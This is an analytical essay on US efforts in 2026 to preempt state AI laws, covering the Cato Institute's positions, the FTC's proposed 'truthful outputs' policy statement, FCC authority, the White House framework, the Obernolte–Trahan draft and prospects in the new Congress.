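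Federal pressure may have affected state legislatures even without a list. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that preemption efforts may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, but did not dramatically reduce the number of laws passed. Legislators also drop bills for other reasons, so it is uncertain how much the order contributed.

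### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

Cato has published a detailed response on only one agency, the FTC. In July 2026, almost four months after the deadline, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices.

The commission's argument has three steps:

1. AI companies lead customers to expect that a model will try to give accurate answers and do what the user asks.
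2. A company that secretly steers the model towards another goal, such as an ideological one, therefore deceives its customers.
3. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it.

Ordinary errors would not count as deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission is concerned with deliberate design choices, and that a company could avoid liability by disclosing them prominently. A sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

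The FTC's main example is Colorado. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed its original act. The FTC argues that the replacement raises similar problems because a developer could be liable for discrimination by its customers and might alter its model's answers to protect itself.

That is a prediction about how companies will respond, and it does not show that Colorado requires anyone to deceive. Bullock made this objection to the original act in December. He argued that the act prohibited only "unlawful" discrimination and did not require false answers, and that a company would not be deceiving customers if it told them how its model worked. He also knew of no case in which the FTC had used its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

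The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the FTC would be judging which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not preempted. TechFreedom, a technology policy group that often opposes regulation, complained that the commission applied its disclosure principle to one set of viewpoints and not another.

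The FTC has a reasonable answer on speech, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. If a company advertises a model as neutral but secretly makes it partisan, the commission can punish the false advertising without deciding which politics are correct. On preemption, Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of the FTC Act, even if a company can obey both. That argument is weaker, since Colorado does not forbid companies to disclose what they have done. A court would also decide the matter for itself because, as the Brennan Center notes, the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

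In a Cato Institute public comment dated 4 August, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agreed with the FTC that state bills against AI discrimination would violate the free speech rights of developers and users, but objected to the authority the FTC had invoked and the scope of its intervention. They warned that "trading many regulators for one does not solve the problem" if the result still burdens innovation and expression.

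The comment expands on Huddleston's earlier warning about federal decisions on truthfulness. It shows Cato's view of executive action more clearly than either post because it responds to an actual proposal.

### The FCC and disclosure rules

The FCC has the weakest claim to authority. The Communications Act gives it power over communications services, which do not include AI models. After the White House raised the idea in 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act might cover AI.

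Even some advocates of preemption think a president cannot do it by executive order. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of overriding state AI laws, who studied the precedents and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine also makes preemption by an agency harder to defend, because an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

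The strongest defense of the order is that Trump asked the FCC only to consider a standard, and opening that inquiry is almost certainly lawful. Neither Cato post discusses the FCC, but Huddleston warned in the first that preemption might give federal agencies "greater unchecked authority" over AI. A disclosure standard based on a stretched reading of the Communications Act would fit that description.

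The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI order* says Carr had already opened the FCC proceeding in response to the order, but Axios reported in April that this step was still waiting for the Commerce list. Axios's account is more plausible because the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication.

### Other free-market and conservative groups

The R Street Institute, also on the right, shared Cato's support for the order's aim and its worry about the methods. R Street's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* was among the most favourable responses, calling the order "a welcome development" that could restrain the most excessive state laws until Congress acted. But it also warned agencies not to use the process to expand their authority without clear permission from Congress, a risk that the FTC and FCC provisions both carry.

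In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Jipping and Malcolm (2025) of the conservative Heritage Foundation considered a national framework "possible, even laudable". Their support depended on how officials defined words such as "onerous", because a broad definition could stop states from using powers that the Constitution reserves to them. They gave the example of Texas's law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, which the Supreme Court had upheld. They also doubted that the dormant Commerce Clause would apply to state AI laws that treat local and outside companies alike. Huddleston was more hopeful about the Commerce Clause argument and less worried about the states' reserved powers.

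The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, feared the federal government more than either of them did. It argued that the order "does not so much deregulate AI as federalize it". It accepted the BEAD condition as a stopgap but wanted the government to end the programme rather than use it as a "federal cudgel". It also warned that a progressive administration could use federal disclosure rules to impose its views about equity or speech on AI models.

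Huddleston's short December 2025 post on the signed order was closest to R Street's position. The August comment she wrote with Inserra and Londoño was closer to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's, because by then the FTC had shown how a federal agency might replace state control over AI speech with its own.

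## What Cato wants Congress to do instead

Huddleston would rather have Congress preempt state AI laws by statute. In her Cato Institute post on the leaked draft order, she argued that a statute would avoid the order's main weaknesses, since it would stay in force under a new president and change the law without waiting for the courts. Lawmakers could also write it to leave some matters to the states.

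A statute would still lead to lawsuits, because judges would have to decide which state laws conflict with it. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution bars Congress from ordering state legislatures not to pass laws, and that preemption must regulate private parties. A bare moratorium might pass this test if courts read it as giving AI developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, but a statute that also sets federal rules for developers would be safer.

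### Two models from the early internet

Huddleston's examples are the Internet Tax Freedom Act and Section 230, which she credits with preventing a patchwork of state laws when the internet was new.

In the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, Congress barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also barred discriminatory taxes on online commerce, such as a tax on online sales of goods that shops could sell tax-free. States could still charge their ordinary sales taxes. The ban initially lasted three years, and Congress kept renewing it until making it permanent in 2016.

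This is the closer precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws, because Congress restrained the states without replacing their rules with a federal scheme. But a tax on internet access is easy to recognise, and a state forbidden to impose one loses only revenue. Laws on AI development are harder to define, and residents could lose a protection if Congress blocked them.

Section 230, part of a 1996 communications law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a user defames someone, the victim can sue the user but usually not the website. States may enforce laws consistent with this rule but may not impose liability that contradicts it.

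Section 230 deals with a narrower problem than AI preemption would, namely who is liable for another person's words. The victim can still sue the author, but when an AI model produces the harmful words, there may be no other author to sue. Section 230 goes further in another respect, because it blocks some claims under generally applicable laws, such as defamation, that Huddleston would let states apply to AI.

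Her two models also avoid the unchecked agency power that she feared preemption might bring, since neither created a new regulator.

### Huddleston's four principles

Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, restated four principles for AI policy that she had first set out in 2023:

- consider whether existing regulations already cover a concern
- prevent a patchwork of state policies that could disrupt innovation
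- improve AI literacy and education, in response to fears about jobs and misinformation
- consider safeguards for the government's own use of data and AI

Together they make up what Cato calls a light-touch approach. Under this approach, the government presumes that entrepreneurs are free to use a general-purpose technology and responds narrowly to specific concerns about specific applications. Huddleston argues that nobody in 2026 can know everywhere AI is headed, just as nobody in 1996 could have known everywhere the internet was headed. As a warning, she cites AI products that Europe's data protection law initially kept companies from launching there.

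Only the second principle calls for preemption, since a state could follow the other three on its own. Her point about uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, whether state or federal. It is also a reason to be cautious about long-lasting preemption, because Congress cannot know which powers the states will later need.

### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House released the legislative framework that Section 8 of the December order had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep their zoning powers, including over where companies put AI infrastructure.

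Frazier welcomed the framework in a Cato Institute statement, arguing that state regulation driven by fear would stifle the country's AI hopes with red tape. In a longer post for Cato, he compared AI policy to a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He thought each layer might need a different mix of federal and state control, depending on how much regulating it would affect the whole country. For example, the federal government would lead on training and deploying models, while states would decide where a data centre may go.

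The layers are more flexible than a single line between interstate and intrastate matters, but they do not settle the hardest cases. For example, a hiring tool is an application built on a model, and a state rule against biased results may require changes to the application or the model.

Frazier also criticised parts of the framework. The White House wanted "privacy protective" age checks for AI services, but he suggested that such checks may not exist, citing a letter from hundreds of computer scientists. The White House would also leave courts to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Frazier wanted Congress to declare such training lawful, because the largest companies already hold large stores of data and start-ups struggle to compete while the question is open.

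Frazier was harsher about the framework's position on free speech. He supported its request that Congress stop federal officials from coercing AI companies over content, but he saw "an apparent hypocrisy" in it, given the administration's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic and its use of the FCC and the FTC to influence private speech.

Cato does not support every federal AI bill. Senator Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, drafted a 291-page bill. According to AlterNet's *'Make users numb'*, Frazier and Huddleston rejected it as "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation".

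### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. The draft would also preserve generally applicable laws and common-law claims, which rest on court-made rules such as negligence.

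According to Trahan's office, the draft would stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another law on content watermarks. The office described the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that federal law would impose similar duties, which state attorneys general could enforce. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

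The federal duties would fall mainly on companies that develop advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Private auditors would check their work twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would license the auditors. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

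Huddleston responded on 9 June, before Cato had analysed the details. She thought the draft was important "regardless of its specifics" because it was a sign that Congress recognised the problem with both a patchwork of state laws and "impermanent" executive orders. She argued that the Constitution gives Congress the role of creating any national AI framework.

Cato gained another argument for a statute three days later, when the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. The company suspended access for everyone because the order was too complex to apply selectively. A Cato Institute review of the draft, apparently by Londoño, contrasted this episode with a system in which companies know the requirements in advance. It concluded that light-touch regulation can help innovation when it replaces officials' unpredictable discretion.

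Londoño therefore accepted more federal regulation than Huddleston's two internet models involved. He thought reporting duties would create a written record for regulators while leaving companies free to manage risks as they saw fit. He preferred private auditors to government ones because officials would then find it harder to block a disfavoured company's model on false safety grounds. But he worried that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulators.

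His greatest concern was that most of the system would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Companies and auditors would have to invest in the new system without knowing whether it would last. The Internet Tax Freedom Act also began with a three-year limit and was renewed, but it banned taxes, so nobody had to build anything to comply with it.

Londoño also doubted that Congress could neatly separate development from use. Even if Washington controlled development, a company might follow California's rules on AI use everywhere it operates. This argument is hard to reconcile with Cato's own division of powers. If Congress should preempt any state rule that companies might adopt nationwide, states could make few rules on private uses of AI. In another Cato Institute post, a colleague who examined the draft's effects on speech called its preemption "fairly narrow" and wanted something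 more meaningful.

The colleague also wanted Congress to restrict the executive powers that officials could use against AI developers, including export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations. The draft's speech provisions mainly order a study of government pressure on AI companies. The draft would also create a more regular process for judging advanced models, but a president could still use export controls as the current president did in June.

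### Objections to preemption by Congress

Cato thought the draft's preemption was too narrow, while Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it was far too broad. Much of the disagreement is over the words "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by what it does, however its drafters describe it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California could not get around federal control of slaughterhouses by banning the sale of certain meat.

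The same reasoning could apply to a state chatbot law if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement AI law and Texas's AI statute, which forbids developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure it would override child safety laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. If he is right, the draft would give Cato more of what it wants than its scholars expected.

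Critics said the draft offered too little protection in return for preempting state laws. Bullock called it the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI, but "net-negative" as written. He worried mainly about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when he expects AI's risks to be greater. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

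Cato replies that existing laws already cover many of the harms, and the draft would preserve those laws. But Londoño's favourable view of the reporting duties suggests that he does not think those laws are always enough.

Bullock proposes a compromise in which Congress would displace state rules on catastrophic risk only by passing federal rules on the same subject. The draft comes close to this for the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Cato wants Congress to go further, because this compromise would leave a patchwork of rules on other subjects. Hung (2026), a law review article on the failed moratorium, rejects the premise that uniformity is inherently stabilising. It favours cooperation between federal and state governments, with room for local experiments.

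**Political opposition.** The defeat of the 2025 moratorium had already shown that many elected officials disliked preemption. Trahan met significant resistance even before she released the draft, and Carson's group ran advertisements against preemption in her home state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock thinks it makes no political sense to override child safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in a bill that has no child safety rules of its own.

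State lawmakers, including those in Colorado and Illinois, kept legislating after the December order, and Huddleston noted in June that a growing number of states were considering their own frameworks. She treats this as more reason for Congress to act. But every new law also gives a state something to defend and that state's members of Congress a reason to vote against preemption.

Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group more sympathetic to preemption, accepts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption cannot happen without a deal between the parties. He holds this view even though all three branches of the federal government are now involved. Neither Huddleston's June post nor Londoño's review explains how to win over the opponents.

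**National security first.** Bullock argues that Congress urgently needs a legal process for handling dangerous models, because officials improvised the June export controls with powers designed for other purposes. Agencies also need years to build expertise, so he wants Congress to start soon and accept narrower preemption. Londoño agrees about the expertise and supports a stronger CAISI, but the two differ over its powers. Bullock praises the draft's broad authority to write regulations, which he thinks would stop companies from publishing empty safety plans. Huddleston's warning about unchecked agencies applies to this kind of authority, although a statute can limit it in ways an executive order cannot.

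### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Londoño's review predicted that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would be split into several bills, and on 23 July Obernolte introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill with the draft's audits and transparency reports. Trahan is a cosponsor. The sponsors say in a summary that the bill will set uniform national standards and avoid a state patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless lawmakers pass it.

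Senators have discussed a stricter law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Ted Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. Companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

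This proposal would test Cato's priorities because it combines preemption with the kind of power over releases that alarmed Cato's scholars in June. Londoño's review had praised the House draft for avoiding "overly prescriptive pre-release vetting regimes".

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said an AI bill was impossible before the November elections and probably also between the elections and January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

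On 7 October Senator Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published six principles for governing advanced AI. According to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, they include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Two days later Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, agreed that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute".

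Democrats then won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for Cato's approach. Some members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but the president prefers a light touch and can veto any bill, so Londoño thinks the two sides could settle on a moderate law.

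The veto gives Trump leverage, since Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override it. But he can use it only to stop a bill, and Democrats who dislike preemption can refuse to pass one. If neither side gives way, state AI laws stay in force.
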